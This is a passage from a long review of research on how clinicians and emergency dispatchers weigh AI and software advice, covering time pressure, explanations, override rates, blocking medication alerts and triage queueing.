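It is somewhat unclear from these counts how the recommendations improved accuracy. Sixteen switches to the right answer in 408 decisions would add about four percentage points, less than half of the raw difference of about ten. Of the answers that participants settled on while the voice was still speaking, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information alone, although the two displays were identical until then. Part of this gap arises because the comparison leaves out participants who later corrected an early mistake, and chance may explain much of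 the rest. If participants had gained mainly by following the recommendations, they should have been more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the two.

Mastrianni and colleagues think that conflicting advice made some participants reconsider. One emergency doctor valued it even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A larger experiment, reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), gives this idea some support. The researchers asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions, using a system that performed worse in such cases. Physicians who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although always following them would have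 led to the best treatment in only 31.8%. Those who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment in 42.9%. The researchers think the recommendations prompted physicians to reassess the patient, which can't help a doctor who has already moved on to something else.

### How the order of advice matters

Time pressure can make people more or less likely to follow software, depending on when they see its recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with non-experts. Rastogi and colleagues showed participants a computer's prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed a recommendation only after participants had given an answer, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to their starting point, a tendency psychologists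 call anchoring.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI recommendation and explanation before they answered with having them answer first. Laypeople played doctors prescribing medicines to sick aliens, which meant solving logic puzzles from a list of symptoms and rules. In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure answered faster when the advice came first, but they also followed wrong advice more often. The researchers did not see this pattern without time pressure.

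Mastrianni and colleagues note that accuracy was similar in both orders. Showing the advice first therefore saved time without clearly lowering average accuracy, presumably because participants copied more of the software's mistakes but made fewer of their own. This tradeoff may be acceptable for puzzles, but whether it is acceptable in an emergency department depends on which mistakes the software makes.

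An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, gave mixed results because participants who had worked under the timer behaved much the same after the researchers removed it. If clinicians respond similarly, a nurse may keep making quick judgements for some time after the queue clears. Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who relied too heavily on the software in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. A hospital may therefore have some staff who need slowing down and others who already check the software's recommendations.

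*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of time pressure with medical experts. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each session, they judged half of the images under a time limit. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

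In about 7% of AI-assisted assessments, an expert changed a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and more when time was limited. The size of an error also matters in triage, because assigning level 4 to a patient who needs level 2 does more harm than assigning level 3.

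The 7% may overstate the AI's effect. Experts' estimates of tumour cells by eye vary widely, so some would probably have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt two weeks later without any advice. This is less of a problem for the comparison between timed and untimed images, since both have the same two-week gap.

Rosbach and colleagues also cite one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. The order of advice may explain part of the difference, but none of the experiments described here varied both order and time pressure with clinicians. If anchoring works the same way at a triage desk, time pressure will make a nurse more likely to stick with whichever came first, the level the software filled in or the nurse's own impression, even if it is wrong.

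### Noticing a conflict and checking it

When AI advice agrees with a clinician's mistaken first view, the clinician has no conflict to notice, and the advice may even strengthen the mistake. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched an expert's wrong estimate reinforced it, which the researchers called false confirmation. Time pressure weakened this effect. In the invented case from the triage desk, the nurse's impression and the software's level 3 matched in this way, so the nurse had no conflict to investigate. The 26 trauma decisions in which participants kept a wrong answer may include some false confirmation, though participants would have kept many of those answers anyway.

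Doctors usually notice wrong advice when it is extreme. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive care doctors in a London simulation suite. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation and could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the software if it were about to give the recommended dose automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations, and two of the six were dangerous, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

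Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. A senior doctor, if available in time, would probably have rejected the recommendation in those cases.

These doctors were not rushed. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 19 participants from the same experiment, reports that each scenario lasted 5.4 minutes on average. The model in the previous section assumed that staff notice 63% of errors within ten minutes, which looks pessimistic given that doctors in the experiment stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations in about half that time. But Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may make doctors look better at stopping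 unsafe advice than they are. The dizzy woman's level 3 was not extreme, and most patients with her symptoms would not have had a stroke.

Eye tracking showed that the doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with about 960 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 700 for safe advice. They did not look significantly more at the explanations beside it, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have compared the dose with what they already knew. That check is quick and works when the dose is absurd, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as whether the patient can walk.

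The doctors also rejected some safe recommendations. A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than any hospital would accept. If only one in a hundred were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Many of these stops might do no harm, since there is no agreed best dose in sepsis and a doctor's own choice may be just as good. But each would take up a doctor's time while other patients waited.

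### Acting on a doubt

A clinician who has noticed a conflict still has to do something about it, and small obstacles can matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is far from medicine, but the result bears on how hospitals design their screens. If accepting level 3 takes one key and choosing level 2 requires a typed reason, the extra effort falls only on the nurse who disagrees. (Clicking past a routine warning takes almost no effort, which creates the opposite problem.)

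Junior staff may also face social obstacles. A surgical resident in the trauma experiment said that in real time they "may be more afraid to go against what the AI says". Other participants worried that colleagues would distrust them or they might face legal consequences. Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 ignored them.

In half of the unsafe intensive care scenarios, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about stopping the software. Doctors stood by their decision in 95% of these cases. Two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe recommendation then allowed it. Two cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate, but they show that a colleague who supports the software can persuade a doctor to accept an unsafe recommendation.

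Experience seems to reduce dependence on advice, though not consistently. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, pathologists relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or more confident when working alone. *What's the Difference?* cites a study by Kücking and colleagues in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept wrong recommendations. In the trauma experiment, however, still being in training was not among the factors associated with accuracy.

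Festor and colleagues found that junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%, a difference that could easily be chance. But junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. Both groups either stopped or asked for a second opinion on about the same share of unsafe recommendations. Junior doctors therefore relied more on another person to complete the check, and this safeguard is lost if nobody senior is free before the consequence window closes.

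Clinicians who rely less on advice don't necessarily judge it better. A senior doctor who ignores every recommendation will never copy the software's mistakes, but will also reject correct advice when their own judgment is wrong.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations, hoping they will help clinicians spot poorly reasoned advice. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations change how far doctors follow advice. Between December 2021 and June 2022, before language-model chatbots were widely used, 32 doctors in Vienna each reviewed the charts of 59 critically ill patients. They estimated each patient's chance of surviving with intensive care, saw the software's estimate, and then estimated it again. They then decided whether the patient should have an intensive care bed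 or palliative care, on the understanding that beds were scarce. For about half of the patients, the software also showed the factors behind its estimate.

The researchers measured how much weight doctors gave the advice. A doctor who first estimates a 60% chance of survival, sees a figure of 40% and settles on 50% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Doctors ignored the advice completely in 30% of cases, and in the others they typically moved about halfway towards it. Weight did not differ significantly between residents and fully qualified specialists.

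Even the typical shift of four percentage points could matter for patients near the limit for admission. Doctors were equally likely to admit or refuse a patient whose chance of survival they put at about 51%, and each additional point multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. For a patient at that limit, four more points would raise the probability of admission to intensive care from 50% to about 64%.

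This was a weak test of good explanations because the researchers filled the display with random values and included some fictional factors. Yet doctors later rated their trust in the system with explanations at a median of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the one without. Even a meaningless explanation can apparently make software seem more trustworthy. The experiment measured influence, not accuracy, and doctors took about three minutes per patient, which is rapid only by the standards of intensive care.

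*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations.

Language models offer a more persuasive kind of explanation, an answer with links to medical sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

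These doctors changed their answers in response to the software much more often than the trauma staff had. When they were wrong and the software was right, they adopted its answer in 64% of cases, compared with 23% in the trauma experiment. When they were right and the software was wrong, they gave up their answer in 35% of cases, compared with 6%. The shortage of time may explain some of this difference, but the tasks, the doctors and the software also differed.

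Doctors were much more likely to resist the software's errors when its citations did not seem to support them. Among cases where the doctor was right and the software was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the software, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and doctors already convinced by the wrong answer may have been more willing to see support for it. The association is still worrying for emergencies, where few doctors have time to check whether a source says what the software claims. Mastrianni and colleagues mention earlier research in which emergency physicians raised this concern about time.

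In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that wrong advice from a language model misled doctors in a trial by Qazi and colleagues, even though the doctors had training in AI literacy. He cautions that evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with design limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

Clinicians' ability to catch the software's mistakes matters more when it makes them often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 477 readings, pathologists got the diagnosis right with the AI after getting it wrong alone, and in 32 they lost accuracy. In 12 of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, they adopted its prediction in a way that could have harmed the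 patient. With a model this accurate, the benefits far exceed the mistakes, even if doctors are not especially good at catching them.

### A required first answer and displayed uncertainty

Another way to protect clinicians' judgement is to hide the recommendation until they have entered their own answer, so that they have already formed a view when they see advice that conflicts with it. In research that Mastrianni and colleagues review, this also tends to make people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, and users find such systems less useful. In dermatology, doctors still abandoned 23 correct answers after committing to them.

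Whether doctors receive the AI's opinion before or after forming their own may have little effect on average accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. The effect on time is less certain. Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure were slower when they had to answer first, but cite a study of clinical imaging in which the order did not affect time.

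Requiring triage nurses to choose a level before seeing the software's could add little time, since they have to choose one anyway. The more serious risk is that a hurried nurse will then stick to the first answer, as Cao and colleagues' participants did. The requirement would not have helped the dizzy woman, because the nurse would have entered 3, the software would have recommended 3, and the nurse would have moved on with more confidence.

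Showing uncertainty has less evidence behind it than giving explanations or requiring clinicians to answer first. Festor and colleagues suggest that software that shows its own uncertainty might help doctors tell sound advice from flawed advice, but their experiment did not test this. Mastrianni and colleagues' display showed a level of risk together with each recommendation, so the separate effect of showing risk is unknown. In their preliminary survey, 15 of 19 physicians wanted to see the patient's probability of needing the treatment. Yet in later interviews, one emergency physician who saw the words "medium risk" asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

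Displaying uncertainty can prevent errors only if the software also reports lower confidence when it is wrong. The triage model in the dizzy woman's case does not predict stroke, so it cannot display any uncertainty about stroke. A high confidence figure beside the level 3 could have discouraged the nurse from asking her to stand.

A method that improves accuracy may still be too slow for an emergency. *AI Consilium* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In the trauma experiment, recommendations did not lengthen decisions, although a third of the time the participant did not wait to see them. An extra minute spent on an explanation may be worthwhile when the clinician has several hours to decide. When there are only five minutes, a short recommendation that appears before the clinician has decided is probably more useful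 than a thorough one that appears afterwards, provided it is accurate enough at that stage. Software that waits for more findings can give better advice, but the clinician may decide before the advice appears.

### What vignettes leave out

A vignette is a written or recorded case with a fixed set of facts. Participants in the trauma experiment could not examine the child again or send for another test, so they could check only by thinking harder. In a real emergency, checking often means getting a new fact, and the time this takes is central to the decision. A vignette experiment can't measure how often a nurse under pressure would do this kind of check, such as asking the patient to stand.

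A countdown in an experiment also differs from a queue of patients, because a participant who thinks for another ten seconds uses only his or her own time, whereas a nurse who does so also keeps the next patient waiting. The experiments mostly lack interruptions, fatigue and colleagues' opinions, and they give individuals decisions that teams usually make. Laxar and colleagues found no change in the weight doctors gave to advice over a session of about three hours, but this is little evidence of how doctors weigh advice at the end of a night shift.

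The experiments may overstate how carefully clinicians watch for errors. A quarter to a third of the recommendations participants saw were wrong, and the trauma staff knew that the system could make mistakes. A nurse who has seen hundreds of reasonable triage levels in a row may look less closely at the next one. The online format may have had the opposite effect. Trauma staff may have skipped the recommendation in so many cases because they wanted to finish the questionnaire, while in a resuscitation room the screen would have stayed in front of them.

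The correct answers in these studies are also uncertain. Two physicians reviewed each trauma patient's chart to decide whether the child had needed blood, but the researchers counted neurosurgery as necessary if the child had received it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* used simulated outcomes, so a treatment was optimal only according to the researchers' model.

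The intensive care doctors could examine a mannequin and were under no time pressure. The trauma staff worked under time pressure, without a patient to examine. None of the experiments described here tested triage nurses assigning an acuity level to a real patient while other patients waited.

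## Why correct warnings are overridden, and what happens when override is blocked

Correct advice doesn't help if the clinician ignores it. The trauma staff, for example, usually kept a wrong answer even when the software's advice was right. Researchers have tested two obvious remedies in randomised trials: a model that outperforms the clinician, and a warning that the clinician can't simply dismiss. The better model made no clear difference, and a review board halted the trial of the warning.

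### Why most warnings about rare events are false

A model can be good at telling sick patients from healthy ones even if most of its warnings are false. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied software that analyses calls to Copenhagen's emergency line and warns the dispatcher when the patient may be in cardiac arrest. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 (0.66%) concerned an arrest. The software flagged 85.0% of the arrests (its sensitivity) and 2.6% of the other calls (a specificity of 97.4%).

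In 10,000 such calls, about 66 concern an arrest and 9,934 do not. The software flags 56 of the 66 arrests. It also flags 2.6% of the other calls, which is 258. That makes 314 warnings, of which 56 are true, or about 18%. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and π the share of calls that concern an arrest, the share of warnings that are true is

sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

If 10% of calls concerned an arrest, 78% of the software's warnings would be true. At the real rate, raising its sensitivity to 100% would help very little, because the 258 false warnings would remain and only 20% of warnings would be true. To make half of its warnings true, the developers would have to raise its specificity from 97.4% to about 99.4%. Posterior strokes are more common among dizzy patients, at about 4%, than arrests are among calls. A stroke warning for these patients with the Copenhagen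 software's accuracy would be true 58% of the time, but only 26% of the time if its specificity fell to 90%.

Alert fatigue can develop when most warnings are false. A clinician who investigates five warnings and finds nothing in four of them learns that checking usually wastes time. Quickly dismissing the next warning is usually right, but the clinician dismisses true warnings too, because they look the same as false ones. Frequent false alarms erode trust and make clinicians less responsive, according to Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

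Acting on a warning can be right even when the warning is probably false. A flagged call in Copenhagen was 27 times as likely as an average call to concern a cardiac arrest. By the treatment threshold described earlier, a dispatcher should act on an 18% probability if the benefit of acting on a true warning is more than about 4.6 times the harm of acting on a false one. Sending an ambulance to someone whose heart may have stopped plausibly meets that test. The same probability would not justify giving a dangerous drug with a modest benefit.

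### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran their trial from September 2018 to December 2019. The software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second as the caller and dispatcher talked. When the probability passed a set limit, a computer randomly showed or suppressed the warning. Dispatchers, most of them nurses and the rest paramedics, could ignore a warning. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

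The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the software had suspected an arrest and a national registry later confirmed one.

| | Warning shown (318 calls) | Warning suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the change in recognition between a loss of two percentage points and a gain of seven. The software identified arrests after an average of 1.39 minutes, about 20 seconds sooner than the dispatchers who saw its warning. In 22 of the 318 calls with a warning, the software correctly identified an arrest that the dispatcher never recognised.

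Part of the explanation is that the trial left little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests without help, so following every alert would have added at most 9.5 points. Across all arrests in the processed calls, flagged or not, dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The software probably tended to miss the same calls as the dispatchers, and so gave them the least help with the arrests they were most likely to miss.

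The warnings also had no visible effect on speed. Dispatchers who saw a warning recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, on average. In the other group, recognition came 22 seconds after the suppressed warning would have appeared. Dispatchers seem to have kept questioning the caller until they had heard enough to decide for themselves.

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the warnings and say they should have given the dispatchers more training. Distrust is a plausible reason, since more than four in five warnings were false. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the software did not explain its predictions, though the experiments described earlier give little reason to think that explanations would have solved the problem. Fatigue from the number of warnings is less likely. The computer assigned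 2,581 calls to the warning group over 16 months, or about five a day for the whole centre, so each dispatcher would have seen warnings only occasionally and true ones rarely.

If dispatchers had followed every warning in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, which is 28 for each additional arrest and a 2.7% increase in such dispatches. That increase seems acceptable for a condition in which survival falls by several percentage points a minute, unless the extra ambulances delay the response to other emergencies, which the trial did not measure.

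### Later dispatch studies

The evidence has grown slowly. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) found 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, and eleven described new models that their developers had tested only on data from the same source as the training data.

In one of the other studies, by Byrsell and colleagues, the software recognised arrests after a median of 72 seconds and dispatchers after 94, almost the same lead as in Copenhagen. In a 2023 analysis of a system already in use, also by Blomberg's group, missed arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, or language barriers. Breathing also misleads dispatchers, because a person in cardiac arrest may gasp for some time. This supports the suspicion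 that the same calls are difficult for both software and dispatchers.

The second randomised trial had a more encouraging result. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which took place at two Swedish dispatch centres where several low-priority patients were often waiting for one ambulance. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the screen marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher then conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls and could choose someone else.

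The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who later had the worst vital signs, or tied for worst, on a standard early warning score. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the software and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choices would have been correct in 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63), which only just reached significance. Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that a different random seed in their method for filling in missing vital signs could change whether the result is significant. They also suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the software's choice did not appear. Lee and colleagues rate the trial's risk of bias as high and the Copenhagen trial's as "some concerns".

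Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the software ranked highest in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when they could not see the ranking. They were more willing to follow the software than Copenhagen dispatchers were, perhaps because they had asked for the advice, it arrived when they had to choose between patients, and one patient had to come first regardless. Copenhagen dispatchers received unrequested warnings in the middle of a conversation.

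In the Swedish trial, dispatchers departed from the ranking in about 126 cases. If they had followed it every time, an estimated 72.2% of choices would have been correct instead of 68.3%, a net gain of roughly 26 correct choices. The overrides therefore lowered accuracy overall, though some were certainly right. This analysis was not part of the original plan.

The screen also showed whether the model was confident in its ranking. The model's first choice was correct 78.5% of the time when it was confident and 67.4% when it was not. Dispatchers followed that choice almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%), so they did not use the confidence marker to decide when to override the model.

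### Overrides of medication warnings

Hospitals have a longer record with medication warnings, most of which come from fixed rules rather than machine learning. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, and some hospitals have recorded override rates as high as 96% for drug interactions.

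*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2018) examined three years of warnings at a large American teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Based on the reasons clinicians gave, the researchers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate.

That average combines very different rates. Doctors were right in 98% of their overrides of duplicate-drug warnings and 96.5% of their overrides of allergy warnings, but in only 2.2% of their overrides of warnings that recommended a different drug or dose because of poor kidney function. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides of every kind would therefore put much of its effort into persuading doctors to obey warnings they were right to dismiss. Removing most of the duplicate-drug warnings might do more good, since it would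 interrupt doctors less and perhaps leave them more attention for the kidney warnings.

In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) linked overrides to patient outcomes. Two reviewers independently assessed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Harmful or potentially harmful drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. By those rates, the inappropriate overrides, less than a fifth of the total, preceded more than half of these events.

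The link is strong, but it does not prove that obeying the warnings would have prevented all of those events. Patients who receive poor prescribing decisions may be sicker or have more complicated treatment, and some would have come to harm anyway. Harm also followed some appropriate overrides. A doctor may knowingly accept a dangerous interaction because the patient needs both drugs, in which case the right precaution is closer monitoring.

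### Sepsis warnings

Machine-learning sepsis warnings combine the difficulties of the other two kinds. Sepsis is uncommon among the patients a hospital screens, its early signs are vague, and the clinician has to judge whether to investigate, treat or wait.

US hospitals report their performance on SEP-1, a government measure that requires blood tests, antibiotics, fluids and other steps, each within a fixed time. A case that misses any step counts as a failure. Nguyen and colleagues describe a prospective study by Gaieski and colleagues of Telesepsis, a system used in five emergency departments. Software monitored patients' records, nurses followed up possible cases, and specialists gave advice remotely. Across more than 56,000 visits, 1,233 of them with confirmed sepsis, SEP-1 compliance rose from 68.4% before Telesepsis was introduced to 78.3% afterward.

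Another system, Sepsis Watch, sends its warnings to a rapid response nurse, who reviews the case and contacts the treating team if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that the system was associated with faster antibiotic treatment. In both systems a nurse reviews the warnings first, so the treating doctor hears only about patients the nurse also considers worrying. This could reduce the doctor's alert fatigue, although the nurse, who still has to deal with the false warnings, may develop it instead.

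These results provide only limited evidence about overrides. The Telesepsis study compared two periods without randomising patients, and it introduced software, nurses and remote specialists together, so it cannot show how much the software contributed. The compliance figures do not measure how many warnings clinicians dismissed, or how many of those were right. Higher compliance may also include unnecessary treatment. Critics of SEP-1 argue that its strict deadlines encourage doctors to give broad-spectrum antibiotics to patients who may not need them, and fixed volumes of fluid to patients whose heart or lungs may not tolerate them.

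### A warning that blocks the order

A hospital can stop doctors from dismissing warnings that matter. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of this approach that the two and their colleagues had published in 2010. The trial began in August 2006 and included nearly 2,000 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals.

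The warning concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes warfarin more likely to cause bleeding. If a clinician in the intervention group ordered one for a patient already taking the other, the software blocked the order. This was "nearly" a hard stop because the clinician could get around it by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating on the screen that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven warnings. In the control group, the software did not block anything, and a pharmacist telephoned the clinician about the interaction, which was already normal practice.

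The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the same drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 warnings in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered a warning. Few changes to prescribing software have had such a large effect, though the effect began to fade after the first three months.

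The hospitals' review board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group such an obviously useful warning. It stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the intervention group had received treatment they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three.

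Strom and Schinnar checked the four patients' records and found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. They do not claim to know whether the hard stop did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. The warnings in the intervention group involved 52 patients. If the difference of 44 percentage points in responses applied to patients as well as warnings, the hard stop spared about 23 of them the combination, and it delayed or denied needed treatment to four. By this rough calculation, the hard stop did more good than harm if the combination's added risk of serious bleeding was more than about a sixth of the risk that such a delay would do equally serious harm. That may well be true, but four cases are too few to estimate the rate of delays with any confidence.

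The benefit may also be smaller than the response rates suggest. Some clinicians in the control group may have cancelled one of the drugs after the ten minutes had passed, once the pharmacist called. Every abandoned order also counted as a desired response, even if the patient urgently needed the drug.

Although no patients were injured, the delays are worrying for time-critical care. Blood thinning and infection prevention usually allow hours or days for correction, and some of these patients still waited up to three days for their drug. A missing order is hard to notice because no nurse questions it and nothing appears on the patient's chart. In the dizzy woman's case, the doctor ordered the clot-dissolving drug 75 minutes before the 4.5-hour limit. A hard stop that correctly detected a blood thinner in her records might save her from a fatal haemorrhage. But if the record was out of date,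 the block would last until somebody reached a pharmacist, and brain tissue would die in the meantime.

Strom thinks hospitals should use such warnings "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Acne treatment isn't urgent, so a mistaken block does little harm, while a mistaken prescription can do permanent damage. In an emergency, either mistake can do permanent damage, so the case for a hard stop is much weaker unless a clinician at the bedside can lift it within seconds.

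### Measuring the quality of overrides

Hospitals often judge a warning by its override rate because the software records it automatically. The Copenhagen figures show how misleading this rate can be. Suppose three teams of dispatchers each receive 1,000 warnings, of which 178 are true.

| Team | Override rate | Overrides that were right | True warnings dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses only the false warnings | 82% | 100% | 0 of 178 |
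| Dismisses 82% at random | 82% | 82% | 146 of 178 |
| Dismisses everything | 100% | 82% | 178 of 178 |

The first two teams have the same override rate, although one makes no mistakes and the other misses most of the arrests. The share of overrides that were right distinguishes those two teams but not the second from the third, because when most warnings are false, even a team that pays no attention will be right most of the time. A hospital therefore also needs to measure the share of true warnings that its staff dismissed, which ranges from none to all in the table.

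Finding out which overrides were right requires reviewing the cases, not just counting them. The reviewer should preferably not know how the patient fared, because a reasonable decision can have a bad outcome. The review should also include a sample of accepted warnings, since accepting a false one can harm a patient too. Treatment can make it unclear whether a warning was correct. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis warning and the patient never deteriorates, the warning may have been false or the antibiotics may have worked.

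Delay should be measured separately from override. A dispatcher who accepts a correct warning after two minutes of further questions has not overridden it, but the patient has lost most of the warning's benefit. Quickly dismissing a false warning causes almost no delay, while a telephone call to lift a hard stop may delay treatment enough to outweigh the benefit of the warning. It can be difficult to decide when to start timing. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study at three hospitals in which reviewers agreed on when a patient's sepsis had begun in only 36% of cases. For overrides, it is more reliable to start timing when the warning appears, and timing should continue until the patient receives the treatment or someone reasonably decides against it.

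The Swedish dispatch trial came closest to measuring all of this together, recording how often dispatchers followed the software, how often each choice was correct and how long it took. The median time from comparing the patients to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the software's advice and 202 seconds without it. That comparison was also unplanned, and the dispatchers knew when they were receiving advice. Following the software would probably have sent more ambulances to the sickest patient, but a manager who saw only the 19% override rate might have concluded that the dispatchers were showing healthy independence.

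## AI in emergency department triage

A triage nurse's decision affects everyone in the waiting room, while the Swedish dispatchers compared a few patients at a time. Triage software produces a score, a rule turns the score into an acuity level, and the nurse accepts or changes that level. The level determines how long the patient waits, and that wait causes most of the harm when the level is too low.

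### From a score to a place in the queue

The system that Levin and colleagues describe estimates probabilities, so it needs cut-offs to turn them into triage levels. In a hypothetical example, it recommends level 2 when the estimated probability of critical care reaches 5%. Patients at 5.1% and 4.9% have nearly the same estimated risk, but the system would recommend a more urgent level for the first. Lowering the cut-off to 3% would change many recommendations without changing the model. If the screen shows only the level, clinicians can't see how close the patient was to the cut-off.

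Some products leave nurses almost no role in triage decisions. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* mentions tools that can reorder an emergency department's queue with little human input.

In American emergency departments, a patient's ESI level also determines their route through the department. Patients at either end of the scale have a clear path, and staff see the most urgent within minutes, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023). Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a "fast track", where staff treat minor problems quickly without using a bed. Level 3 patients usually wait longest, which makes level 3 a particularly bad level to assign to a patient with an unrecognised stroke.

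### How priority changes the wait

A simple queue shows how much the triage level matters. One doctor treats one patient at a time and never interrupts a treatment. Five patients an hour arrive at random, and one in five is urgent. Treatment times vary widely (the calculation assumes an exponential distribution) but average ten minutes, so the doctor can treat six patients an hour.

Let λ be the number of arrivals an hour, μ the number of patients the doctor can treat in an hour, and ρ = λ/μ the share of time the doctor is busy, here five-sixths. If the doctor takes patients in order of arrival, the mean wait is

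ρ/(μ − λ) = (5/6)/(6 − 5) hours = 50 minutes

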